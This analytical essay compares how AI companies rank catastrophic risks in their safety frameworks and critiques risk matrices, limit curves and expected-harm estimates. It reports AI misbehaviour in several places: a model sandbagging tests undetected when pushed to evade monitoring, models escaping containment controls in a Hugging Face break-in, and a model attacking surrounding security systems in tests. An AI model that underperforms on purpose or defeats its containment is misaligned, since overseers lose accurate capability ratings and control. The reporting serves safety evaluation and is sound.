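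Governments are an even bigger exception to the one-in-a-million assumption, because scientists in a state weapons program are paid to make the attempt. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical programs. Such a program could also cause a disaster by accident. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. If one program had a contagious agent that could kill 10 million people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of escape each year would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, more than the 300 expected from specialists acting alone.

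Putting severity first therefore seems reasonable, mainly because of well-funded groups and states. The case would be much weaker if only isolated individuals might attack.

### Why Anthropic excluded some insiders

Anthropic relied on breadth of access in May 2025 when it made what it called "a minor revision" to its ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard sets how well the company must protect a model's weights from theft once the model might help novices make known weapons. The revised standard excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, from the attackers it covers. It also excluded all state-controlled insiders, while the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated ones.

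Anthropic reasoned that the danger from known weapons involves "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to create such broad access, and that the relatively few employees who might be capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk.

The argument works if a thief keeps the model private. If a million novices could misuse a model and 500 employees could steal it, the employees would add only 0.05% to the number of people to worry about. But a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone access. If each of the 500 had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so each year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 0.5%. That may well be lower than the chance of a public jailbreak, but the company can't recall published weights the way it can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic did not say how many employees the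 exclusion covered.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether a thief might make a stolen model widely available without safeguards. It thought this unlikely, partly because the thief would have to do it without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. Shutting down access is realistic if the thief runs a website, but not once thousands of people have copied the model file.

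The number of insiders matters less as the harm each could do grows. A spy who sold a model to one well-funded weapons program would barely widen access to it but could greatly increase the expected number of deaths. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic now recommends that developers protect against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if competitors don't.

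### Which biological thresholds current models meet

Anthropic calls the capabilities in its thresholds for known and novel weapons CB-1 and CB-2. It has placed its recent models between the two.

| Claude model (2026) | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | May meet it, with high uncertainty | Does not meet it |
| Mythos 5, June | Anthropic treats it as meeting it | Does not meet it, but a "much less clear judgment" than before |
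| Opus 5, July | Anthropic treats it as meeting it | Does not meet it |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Meets it | Does not meet it, with some uncertainty |
| Opus 5.5, September | Anthropic treats it as meeting it | Does not meet it |

A company may treat a model as having crossed a threshold simply to be cautious, so treating it that way is a weaker claim than finding that it has crossed. Anthropic made the stronger claim that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

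Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz quotes the main evidence, an exercise in which expert teams had 16 hours to work with the model. In one scenario, involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were.

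These results fit Anthropic's decision. As long as a model can't replace the rare specialist who knows which idea will succeed, the number of teams able to make a novel weapon stays small. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted Anthropic to say what score would have changed the decision. He also doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that Anthropic's decision on that earlier model rested mostly on exercises with human participants. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Exercises with experts are probably the better way to judge whether a model can replace an expert, but they are slow to repeat for every release.

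Anthropic began limiting access before any model had crossed CB-2. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and it gives only vetted people and organizations direct access to Mythos 5.1. OpenAI similarly restricts Astra's most advanced cyber functions.

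## Whether current frameworks put risks in the wrong order

Companies reserve their strictest safeguards for a few capabilities, so it matters whether they have chosen the right ones. Whether they have put the risks in the wrong order depends on what the safeguards are meant to achieve. Reasonable aims include minimizing expected harm and minimizing the chance of a pandemic-scale catastrophe, meaning a single event that kills at least a million people.

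The two aims can conflict, since frequent small attacks can cause more expected deaths than a rare catastrophe. None of the three companies publishes a ranked list of risks, but how they handle each risk indicates its priority. OpenAI tests its major models for the risks it tracks, and the results can delay a release or halt development. It studies a separate list of Research Categories without setting thresholds for them, and handles other risks through its usage rules and general safety work. Google recommends a level of security for each capability.

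A framework can be right to rank a large risk low, because priority also depends on how much harm a company can prevent. If one risk adds 1,000 expected deaths a year and safeguards can prevent 5% of them, the safeguards save 50 lives a year. If another risk adds 200 expected deaths and safeguards can prevent 60% of them, they save 120. A company that wants to save the most lives should start with the smaller risk.

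### Units borrowed from other fields

Some of the units in these frameworks were designed for a different problem. OpenAI's Critical level for biology refers to a new threat comparable to a "CDC Class A" agent. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses the term Category A for its highest-priority agents in preparing for bioterrorism. Its criteria include how easily an agent spreads and how many people it kills, but also whether it might cause public panic and whether health services would need special preparations.

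Category A is a poor measure of how many people a new agent could kill. It includes smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century, and botulism, which doesn't spread from person to person, but not the virus that causes COVID-19. A new virus that killed 1% of the people it infected, compared with about 30% for smallpox, would still cause about 41 million deaths if it infected half the world.

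OpenAI explains the term as high mortality and easy transmission, and refers to millions of deaths, so it probably has something like smallpox in mind. The comparison is also old by the standards of AI, since OpenAI (2023) used it in the first version of the framework. Axios noted that most of the current document dates back to that year.

Google borrowed its security levels from RAND, which ranks them by the attackers a company should be able to keep out, from amateurs to the best-funded state operations. The levels therefore measure the skill of a thief and not the harm that would follow a theft. Google recommends the same level, 2+, for its thresholds on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but for different reasons:

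- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a theft could be "highly damaging", but the people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be good at stealing it.
- For cyberattacks, well-resourced states might want the model, but automated defenses and social adaptation could limit the damage.
- For manipulation, harm comes more slowly and society can defend itself.

The argument about weapons has the same weakness as Anthropic's case for excluding insiders, because a skilled thief could pass the model on to others. Google recommends levels 3 and 4 only for its thresholds on AI research. It acknowledges that RAND did not design the levels for that purpose but calls them the most useful reference available.

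### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI also credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with helping to inform the five criteria it uses to choose which risks to track. It tracks a capability only if the capability creates a risk that meets all five.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | A risk that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | A danger nobody has thought of yet |
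| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | A danger whose key facts are secret |
| Severe | A plausible threat that would reach OpenAI's severity bar | The loss of a democracy with few deaths and little economic damage |
| Net new | An outcome that the same people could not achieve at the same scale and cost without frontier AI | A higher chance of a war that governments could already start |
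| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or have no feasible way to remedy | Slow damage that people could still repair |

A risk that fails one criterion is excluded, whatever its size. If AI raised the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people from 1% to 1.1%, it would add 100,000 expected deaths a year. But the risk could fail the net-new criterion because governments can start such a war without AI. A risk that adds 50 deaths a year and meets all five criteria would get its own thresholds, tests and release rules.

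Requiring a risk to meet all five criteria also makes it easy to exclude one by mistake. If OpenAI had a 10% chance of wrongly failing a risk on each criterion, and the errors were independent, it would exclude 41% of the risks that belonged on the list.

OpenAI can reasonably say that a threshold is useless without a test. If staff can't tell whether a model has crossed it, they might ignore it or use it to block every release. A short list also lets a safety team study each risk in depth. OpenAI can keep working on the other risks as Research Categories, for which it promises to develop threat models and tests and to share summaries of its findings where feasible.

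That is a good argument for requiring that a risk be measurable before writing a threshold for it, but a company that puts most of its effort into tracked risks may neglect larger ones that are harder to measure, like the pandemic in the earlier example. It will also miss dangers that nobody has identified. In 2023, OpenAI planned a continual search for "unknown unknowns", and Mowshowitz argues that such a category is meant to cover dangers without anyone having to identify them first.

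Some Research Categories could also affect the ratings in every tracked category. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. That doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities on its own initiative. But a model that did could get a lower rating for biology than it deserved, so OpenAI says it will either find a way to overcome sandbagging or use a high estimate of the model's true ability.

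### Manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion from the beginning, and in its 2023 framework it compared models with human persuaders. A Low model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a Medium model matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A High model had the influence of a "country-wide change agent", and a Critical model could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. At the time, OpenAI's rules barred it from releasing a model that remained High after safeguards. When the company rated GPT-4o in 2024, the model reached Medium only in persuasion and was Low in the other three categories.

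OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in April 2025. One likely reason is that it had changed the list's purpose. In 2023, it wanted the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. Persuasion makes sense as a tripwire because a model might need to deceive people to escape or obtain dangerous materials. It fits less well on a list of capabilities that each have their own threat model leading to thousands of deaths. The old category had also covered tests of deception and social engineering, which OpenAI moved to Research Categories.

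Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and added a manipulation threshold, which it still calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and if this would reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale. Despite the "lower velocity" of the harm, Google recommends the same security as for weapons and cyberattacks, so it ranks manipulation below only AI research. Google also has a lower, early level for weapons but not for manipulation.

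In May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, this time to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's definition of manipulation includes influence operations and election interference. The company estimates severity and probability for the framework's other three risks, but it has no tiers for manipulation and says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach. The lack of tiers is hard to reconcile with the European code of practice, under which companies should define measurable tiers.

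OpenAI defends itself by arguing that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing before release. This is partly convincing, because a persuasive message may be harmless in one conversation but dangerous when someone sends versions of it from 100,000 fake accounts. Testers who see only the conversation can't detect the campaign, while a company that monitors its users might.

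But this is an argument about which safeguard to use, and OpenAI keeps thresholds for biology even though it also monitors users to prevent biological misuse. Persuasion is also easier to study than weapons, because researchers can ethically test it on volunteers. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much conversations with AI models changed the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The study doesn't show how many votes a real campaign would change, but biology quizzes have the same limitation as evidence of how many weapons people would make.

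Manipulation can meet OpenAI's severity criterion without any attack. Suppose an AI-run campaign persuades 20 million people to refuse a vaccine, and refusing it raises each person's risk of death that year by 1 in 5,000. About 4,000 more people would die. The campaign would still not meet the last of OpenAI's criteria if the deaths came gradually and doctors could persuade people to change their minds.

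Ranking manipulation below biology makes sense if the aim is to prevent a pandemic-scale catastrophe, since manipulation could cause one only through something else, such as a war or an outbreak. If the aim is to minimize expected harm, nobody knows enough to say where manipulation should rank. That uncertainty makes a low priority defensible, but OpenAI's arguments don't justify its move from a rule that could block a release to no threshold at all.

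### Nuclear weapons

OpenAI's 2023 framework grouped nuclear weapons with biological, chemical and radiological ones. In 2025, the company moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its Research Categories. It judged that nuclear risks were likely to be of "substantially greater severity" than radiological ones, which involve spreading radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and it decided to focus its research on nuclear risks. So OpenAI regards the nuclear danger as very severe but has no threshold for it. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds also exclude nuclear weapons, while Google includes them.

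OpenAI gives two kinds of reasons, one about the risk itself and one about research. First, basic information about weapon design is public, but building a working bomb takes classified expertise, specialized equipment and fissile material, such as highly enriched uranium. Second, OpenAI can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

The shortage of fissile material is a good reason to give nuclear terrorism a lower priority. Suppose five groups a year try to build a bomb. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting enough uranium, and a model raises the chance that a group with uranium can make a working bomb from 20% to 60%. If a bomb kills 100,000 people, the added harm is:

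5 × 0.0001 × 0.4 × 100,000 = 20 deaths a year

The known biological weapon in the earlier example added 800 deaths a year, although each successful attack killed only a tenth as many people. The model triples the chance of success in the nuclear case, but hardly anyone gets far enough to benefit.

The result could be very different for governments. Suppose a model helps one more country develop nuclear weapons, and this adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a war that kills 10 million people. That adds 10,000 expected deaths a year, 500 times as many as from nuclear terrorism. A country with its own nuclear engineers might gain little from a chatbot but a lot from a model that can do years of engineering work on uranium enrichment. OpenAI's definition of the research category covers models that speed up nuclear development, so the company has not ignored this possibility.

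The need for secrecy is a weaker reason for having no threshold, because a government can test a model in a classified setting and tell the company only whether it passed. In 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration announced that they had jointly developed an automated filter to distinguish harmful nuclear conversations from legitimate ones. A filter isn't a capability test, but the project shows that companies and governments can cooperate on this subject.

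OpenAI's best defense is that it still guards against nuclear misuse. It trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, tests whether they do, and plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model gains dangerous nuclear abilities. The order may therefore be right for terrorism, on both aims, since a single terrorist bomb would rarely kill a million people. It remains doubtful for governments, and a pandemic-scale catastrophe is most likely to come from a nuclear war between states. OpenAI also has no nuclear threshold, so no result from testing a model's nuclear abilities obliges it to delay a release.

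### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

OpenAI tracks both biology and cybersecurity but uses different units for them. The biological levels mainly describe who could make what, while the cyber levels describe technical feats.

| Level | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Helps novices create known threats |
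| Critical | Finds unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turns them into working attacks with no human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a single high-level goal | Helps experts create highly dangerous new threats, or carries out the full engineering of a threat with no human help |

OpenAI uses High for capabilities that significantly increase the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical for those that could create a new way "with no ready precedent". Neither label corresponds to a number of victims, so a new kind of attack that killed 3,000 people could come under Critical while a familiar kind that killed 3 million came under High.

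OpenAI also moved the two scales in opposite directions between 2023 and 2025. In the first version, a model could reach Critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit flaws in all software projects. The current version requires this only for many well-protected critical systems, which is easier to achieve and to test. In biology, the first version also rated a model Critical if it let anyone create a known threat. OpenAI has removed that condition, which makes Critical harder to reach. Comparing the two Critical labels over time would therefore be misleading, even if the harms had started out equal.

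A High rating also has different consequences in different categories. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains, a High rating for cybersecurity brings the same requirements as one for biology, plus safeguards against the model's misbehavior when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. A High rating for AI self-improvement requires only security controls.

### What Astra's ratings mean

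Astra is the first model to which OpenAI has given different ratings at the top of these scales. The company rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and found it below High for AI self-improvement.

The evidence for the cyber rating is unusually direct. Astra's attacks on hardened software either worked or didn't, and when OpenAI tested it on recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two previously unknown ones. An outside test also supports the distinction between High and Critical. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that, with their cyber safeguards off, both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. OpenAI had rated that model High, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*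 (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The biological ratings depend much more on proxies. To see whether Astra qualified as High, OpenAI gave it four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and compared most of the results with those of strong human experts. Astra passed the cutoff on three tests, but it passed one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% cutoff. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

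Astra did not exceed the cutoff on any of the four tests that OpenAI now uses for the Critical level. In one, it had to predict how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. Its best score was 0.45, and the cutoff was 0.75. OpenAI set three of the four cutoffs partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and calls its approach preliminary. It also uses the biological tests as indicators for chemistry because it considers biology more dangerous. It could therefore miss a model that was unusually good only at chemistry.

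OpenAI can safely watch a model break into a browser on a test computer, but it can't test whether a model can make a dangerous pathogen by letting it try. A model is therefore likely to get a clear Critical rating for cybersecurity sooner than for biology, even if the two abilities advance equally fast. Astra's ratings show which threshold it has met, but they don't show which of its abilities could kill more people.

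Because of the Critical rating, OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, then to a wider group of defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. It also trained the model to refuse more cyber requests. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer, so OpenAI also relies on separate filters and monitoring.

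### The harm recorded so far

Real attacks also increased in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not because attackers had abilities like Astra's. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, largely because people could combine ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

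*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of these attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold in a network for later use. None of this comes close to the severity bar in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Defenders were also finding far more flaws than before. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand in one month, but that officials had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

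This suggests that cost and breadth of access explain more of the current harm than the ability to invent new attacks, which OpenAI's Critical level mostly measures. A cheap model that never reaches Critical could help thousands of criminals use old methods. But the record is weak evidence about the danger from Astra-level models, because OpenAI has restricted the relevant functions and nobody can count the attacks this prevented. Three months is also too short to estimate the rate of rare disasters. Even if none occurs in that time, the true rate could be as high as about 12 a year, at the usual 95% confidence level.

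OpenAI makes a good argument that cyber capabilities are especially urgent because they can defeat protections against everything else. Suppose a model's hacking ability creates a 2% chance each year that its biological safeguards fail, and that their failure would lead to 10,000 deaths. The hacking ability then adds 200 expected deaths a year from biological harm alone. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to contain them, so the concern is more than theoretical.

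That argument also depends on how a model behaves, which the capability label doesn't measure. In tests based on the incident, OpenAI checked whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a lower cyber rating than Astra, tried to do so 56% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra could still do more damage if it misbehaved.

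Timing is another reason to put cybersecurity first for now. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced models to fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities. If other developers will release comparable models within a year, restricting access helps mostly during that year. Defenders can patch a software flaw within days or weeks of finding it, while developing a vaccine for a new pathogen would take much longer.

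Giving cybersecurity a high priority therefore looks reasonable if the aim is to reduce expected harm, since attacks are already common and safeguards can prevent some of them now. Biology should still come first for preventing a pandemic-scale catastrophe, even though Astra has a lower rating in biology than in cybersecurity. The most dangerous mistake would be to set a cutoff for Critical biological capabilities too high, and OpenAI has much less direct evidence about where to set those cutoffs than about Astra's ability to hack a browser.

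## Combining several units in one threshold

A company needs a rule for combining several units of harm if it wants both to reduce expected harm and to prevent a pandemic-scale catastrophe, or if it cares about speed and permanence as well as deaths. Companies and regulators can use a screen that a risk has to pass, a table of scores, a limit on how often events of each size may happen, or an estimate of expected harm. These methods can rank the same risks in different orders.

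### Screens

A screen sorts risks into those that get attention and those that don't, without ranking the risks in either group. If a risk has to pass every test, as with OpenAI's five criteria, the screen can drop a very large risk that fails one test and keep a small one that passes them all.

A company could reduce this problem by requiring a risk to pass most of the tests instead of all of them. If each of five tests has a 10% chance of error, requiring only four passes would cut the share of risks the company wrongly excludes from 41% to about 8%. However, it would also admit risks that truly fail one test.

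A screen can also join its conditions with "or", as California does with deaths and financial losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the probability of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction.

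Those figures are hard to interpret because the two conditions are so unequal. The conditions equate one death with $2 billion, 100 times California's figure. Fifty deaths is a much lower bar than $100 billion, so most of the 62% may come from events that kill 50 or 100 people. Readers therefore learn little about economic disasters from the answer.

The European Union takes a looser approach in the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies that sign it must assess four named risks and look for others. The four are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, companies should consider features such as whether a risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, whether it could arrive faster than people can respond, and whether the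 damage would be hard or impossible to reverse.

Three of the units in this debate (breadth, speed and reversibility) appear in a European rulebook, and a slow harm can still qualify if it is large and permanent. But the list has no weights, so two companies could consider every feature on it and still rank risks differently. One could put cyberattacks first because it gives the most weight to speed, and another could put pathogens first because it emphasizes permanence.

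### Scored matrices

A risk matrix is a table with categories of likelihood along one side, categories of severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. Matrices are popular because people can fill them in without exact numbers. The European code lets companies use one to express their risk estimates.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that risk matrices can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells one of his examples, which compares two fuel leaks under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both get the highest rating for frequency. The standard treats a one-ounce spill as negligible, so it rates the first leak a medium risk and the second a high one. But the first leak spills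 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

The same thing can happen with AI risks. Suppose a company rates a yearly chance between 1% and 10% as medium likelihood, 1,000 to 100,000 deaths as medium severity, and anything above that as high severity. The overall rating is medium if both ratings are medium, and high if one is medium and the other is high.

| Risk | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Matrix rating | Expected deaths per year |
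|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 9% (medium) | 90,000 (medium) | Medium | 8,100 |
| Second attack | 2% (medium) | 110,000 (high) | High | 2,200 |

The second attack gets the higher rating because it falls just above a boundary, even though the first has almost four times as many expected deaths. Finer categories would reduce such errors but not remove them. If each category on both axes spans a factor of ten, the largest risk in a cell can still be 100 times the smallest. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

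The errors are worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, which is roughly the case for AI misuse. Suppose an analyst scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high. Suppose also that the two scores add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low because both scores are low. A risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is rated medium because one score is high. Multiplying the scores gives 0.14 for the first risk and 0.065 for the second, so the ratings put the two in the wrong order.

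When a risk's two scores add up to 0.75, the matrix ranks low and medium risks in the wrong order. If both scores are 0.5 or less, which the matrix rates as low, each must be at least 0.25, and their product is at least 0.125. If one score is above 0.5, which the matrix rates as medium, the other is below 0.25, and the product is always less than 0.125. Every medium risk is therefore smaller than every low one, and a coin flip would pick the larger of the two more often than the matrix does.

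This problem may be less serious in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, but the matrix still correctly separated the medium risks from the low ones. They could produce the error only by adding invented infections that followed the same general pattern. However, the matrix gave the same low rating to infections whose calculated risks differed by a factor of 1,000. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

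Another of Cox's results matters more for catastrophes. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that Cox started from three modest requirements. The top rating should always mean a larger risk than the bottom one, a small change should not move a risk straight from bottom to top, and equal risks should not get opposite ratings. For a three-by-three matrix with three ratings, only one arrangement meets all three requirements. That arrangement gives the lowest rating to anything in the lowest likelihood category, however severe it is.

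The lowest category causes this because it extends down to zero. "Less than 1% a year" includes both a pandemic with a 0.9% chance and one with a one-in-a-billion chance, so the matrix treats them as equally likely. A company that used such a matrix for AI could ignore its largest risks or treat almost impossible events as urgent. The company would do better to divide very low probabilities into several categories.

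Turning categories into numbers can introduce a new mistake. Suppose likelihood has five ranks, from 1 for a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 for 1 in 10, and severity has five ranks, from 1 for ten deaths to 5 for 100,000. Each step is a factor of ten. An event with severity 5 and likelihood 1 causes one expected death a year, and so does an event with severity 3 and likelihood 3. Many scoring systems multiply the ranks, which gives 5 for the first event and 9 for the second. Adding them gives 6 for both, which is correct here because each step multiplies the risk by the same amount. Krisper warns more generally that ranks only show order, so arithmetic on them may have no meaning. A score that adds a 4 for speed to a 3 for reversibility has this problem.

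### Limit curves

Regulators limit accidents at dams and chemical plants with curves that show, for each number of deaths N, the highest acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills at least N people. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains that a regulator who draws such a curve has to choose where it starts, how steeply it falls and where it stops.

If the curve falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as unlikely, and the limit on expected deaths is the same at every size. The Netherlands uses a steeper curve for nuclear plants. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the permitted chance falls with the square of the number of deaths, from 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths to 1 in 10 million for 100 and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in accident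 size therefore reduces the permitted number of expected deaths by a factor of ten, which builds in an aversion to large accidents. Dutch authorities have also used this curve as a guide for chemical plants.

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams in the western states, uses a different rule. Its guideline for a dam's chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 a year if the failure would kill up to ten people. Above ten deaths, the guideline falls in proportion as deaths rise, reaching 1 in a million at 1,000 deaths, and stays there for higher death tolls. A dam whose failure would kill 100,000 people therefore has the same guideline as one whose failure would kill 1,000, so its permitted number of expected deaths is 100 times as high.

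The Bureau of Reclamation argues that making a very safe dam safer eventually costs too much, and that the money would do more good at dams with a higher chance of failure. Australia's guideline for existing dams stops falling at an even higher probability, 1 in 100,000. The bureau's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) quotes the Australian reasoning that engineers can't realistically assure a lower probability for old dams, so the alternative would be to abandon them.

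These choices can reverse the ranking of two risks. Suppose an AI model adds a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people and a 0.01% chance of one that kills 10 million. The next table shows the ratio of each attack's added chance to the permitted chance.

| Limit | Attack that kills 10,000 | Attack that kills 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to deaths | 100,000 times | 1 million times |
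| Falls with the square of deaths | 1 billion times | 10 trillion times |
| Flat at 1 in a million | 10,000 times | 100 times |

The larger attack is the worse violation under either sloping limit, but the smaller attack is worse by a factor of 100 under the flat one. A flat section may be defensible for dams, since a dam can drown only the people below it and they depend on its water. It would be a poor choice for AI, because the events that matter most are all in the range where the curve is flat.

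Even if its slope is right, a limit curve can give unreasonable and inconsistent answers, as Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* The result depends only on the point where a system comes closest to the limit. Suppose accidents that kill N or more people may happen at most 1/N times a year. A plant that has 0.11 accidents a year, each killing ten people, fails because it exceeds the limit of 0.1, with 1.1 expected deaths a year. Another plant has 0.09 accidents a year that kill ten people, 0.009 that kill 100 and 0.001 that kill 1,000. It passes because it meets the limit at every size, with 2.8 expected deaths a year.

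Combining two systems reveals the inconsistency. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, describe one system with 0.1 accidents a year that kill ten people and another with 0.01 accidents a year that kill 100. Each is exactly at the limit of 1/N. If a regulator assesses them together and doubles the limit to 2/N, the pair uses at most 55% of what is allowed, even though neither system has changed.

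An AI company could exploit this by choosing whether to assess its models separately or together, or whether biology and cybersecurity risks share a limit. Evans and Verlander preferred to minimize average harm, with extra weight for large accidents if people want it. Average harms add up across systems, so regrouping the models would not change the total.

### Estimating the harm directly

The most ambitious attempts to do this for AI concern biology. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, on purpose or by accident, and how that chance would change if AI models reached certain abilities or if governments and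 companies adopted certain protections.

The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports an initial median expert estimate of 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It fell back to about 0.4% with safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

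The increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, because each epidemic in the question kills at least 100,000 people. The increase is also 12,000 times the Bureau of Reclamation's lowest guideline for a dam. This comparison is harsh on AI, since the guideline covers one dam and the survey covers every AI model and the whole world. Still, if the experts are even roughly right, AI could add more risk than any dam regulator would accept.

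*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from GovAI, estimates how many deaths a given amount of uplift would cause. It considers AI systems that enable an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and help them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. That adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, but all of their forecasts were very uncertain.

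The two estimates of added probability are close, at 1.2 and 0.85 percentage points. The tenfold gap between 1,200 and 12,000 deaths comes mostly from the size of the epidemic. The survey's question sets only a minimum of 100,000 deaths, while the GovAI figures imply an average of about 1.4 million. Comparing only the final totals could therefore exaggerate how much the forecasters disagree about AI.

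The nonprofit SaferAI and its partners built nine models of cyberattack risk in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each one breaks a type of attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they do. The inputs depend on an AI model's benchmark scores, so an analyst can see how the estimated risk changes as scores rise. Human experts and language models simulating experts supply a range for each input. A computer then draws values from these ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses.

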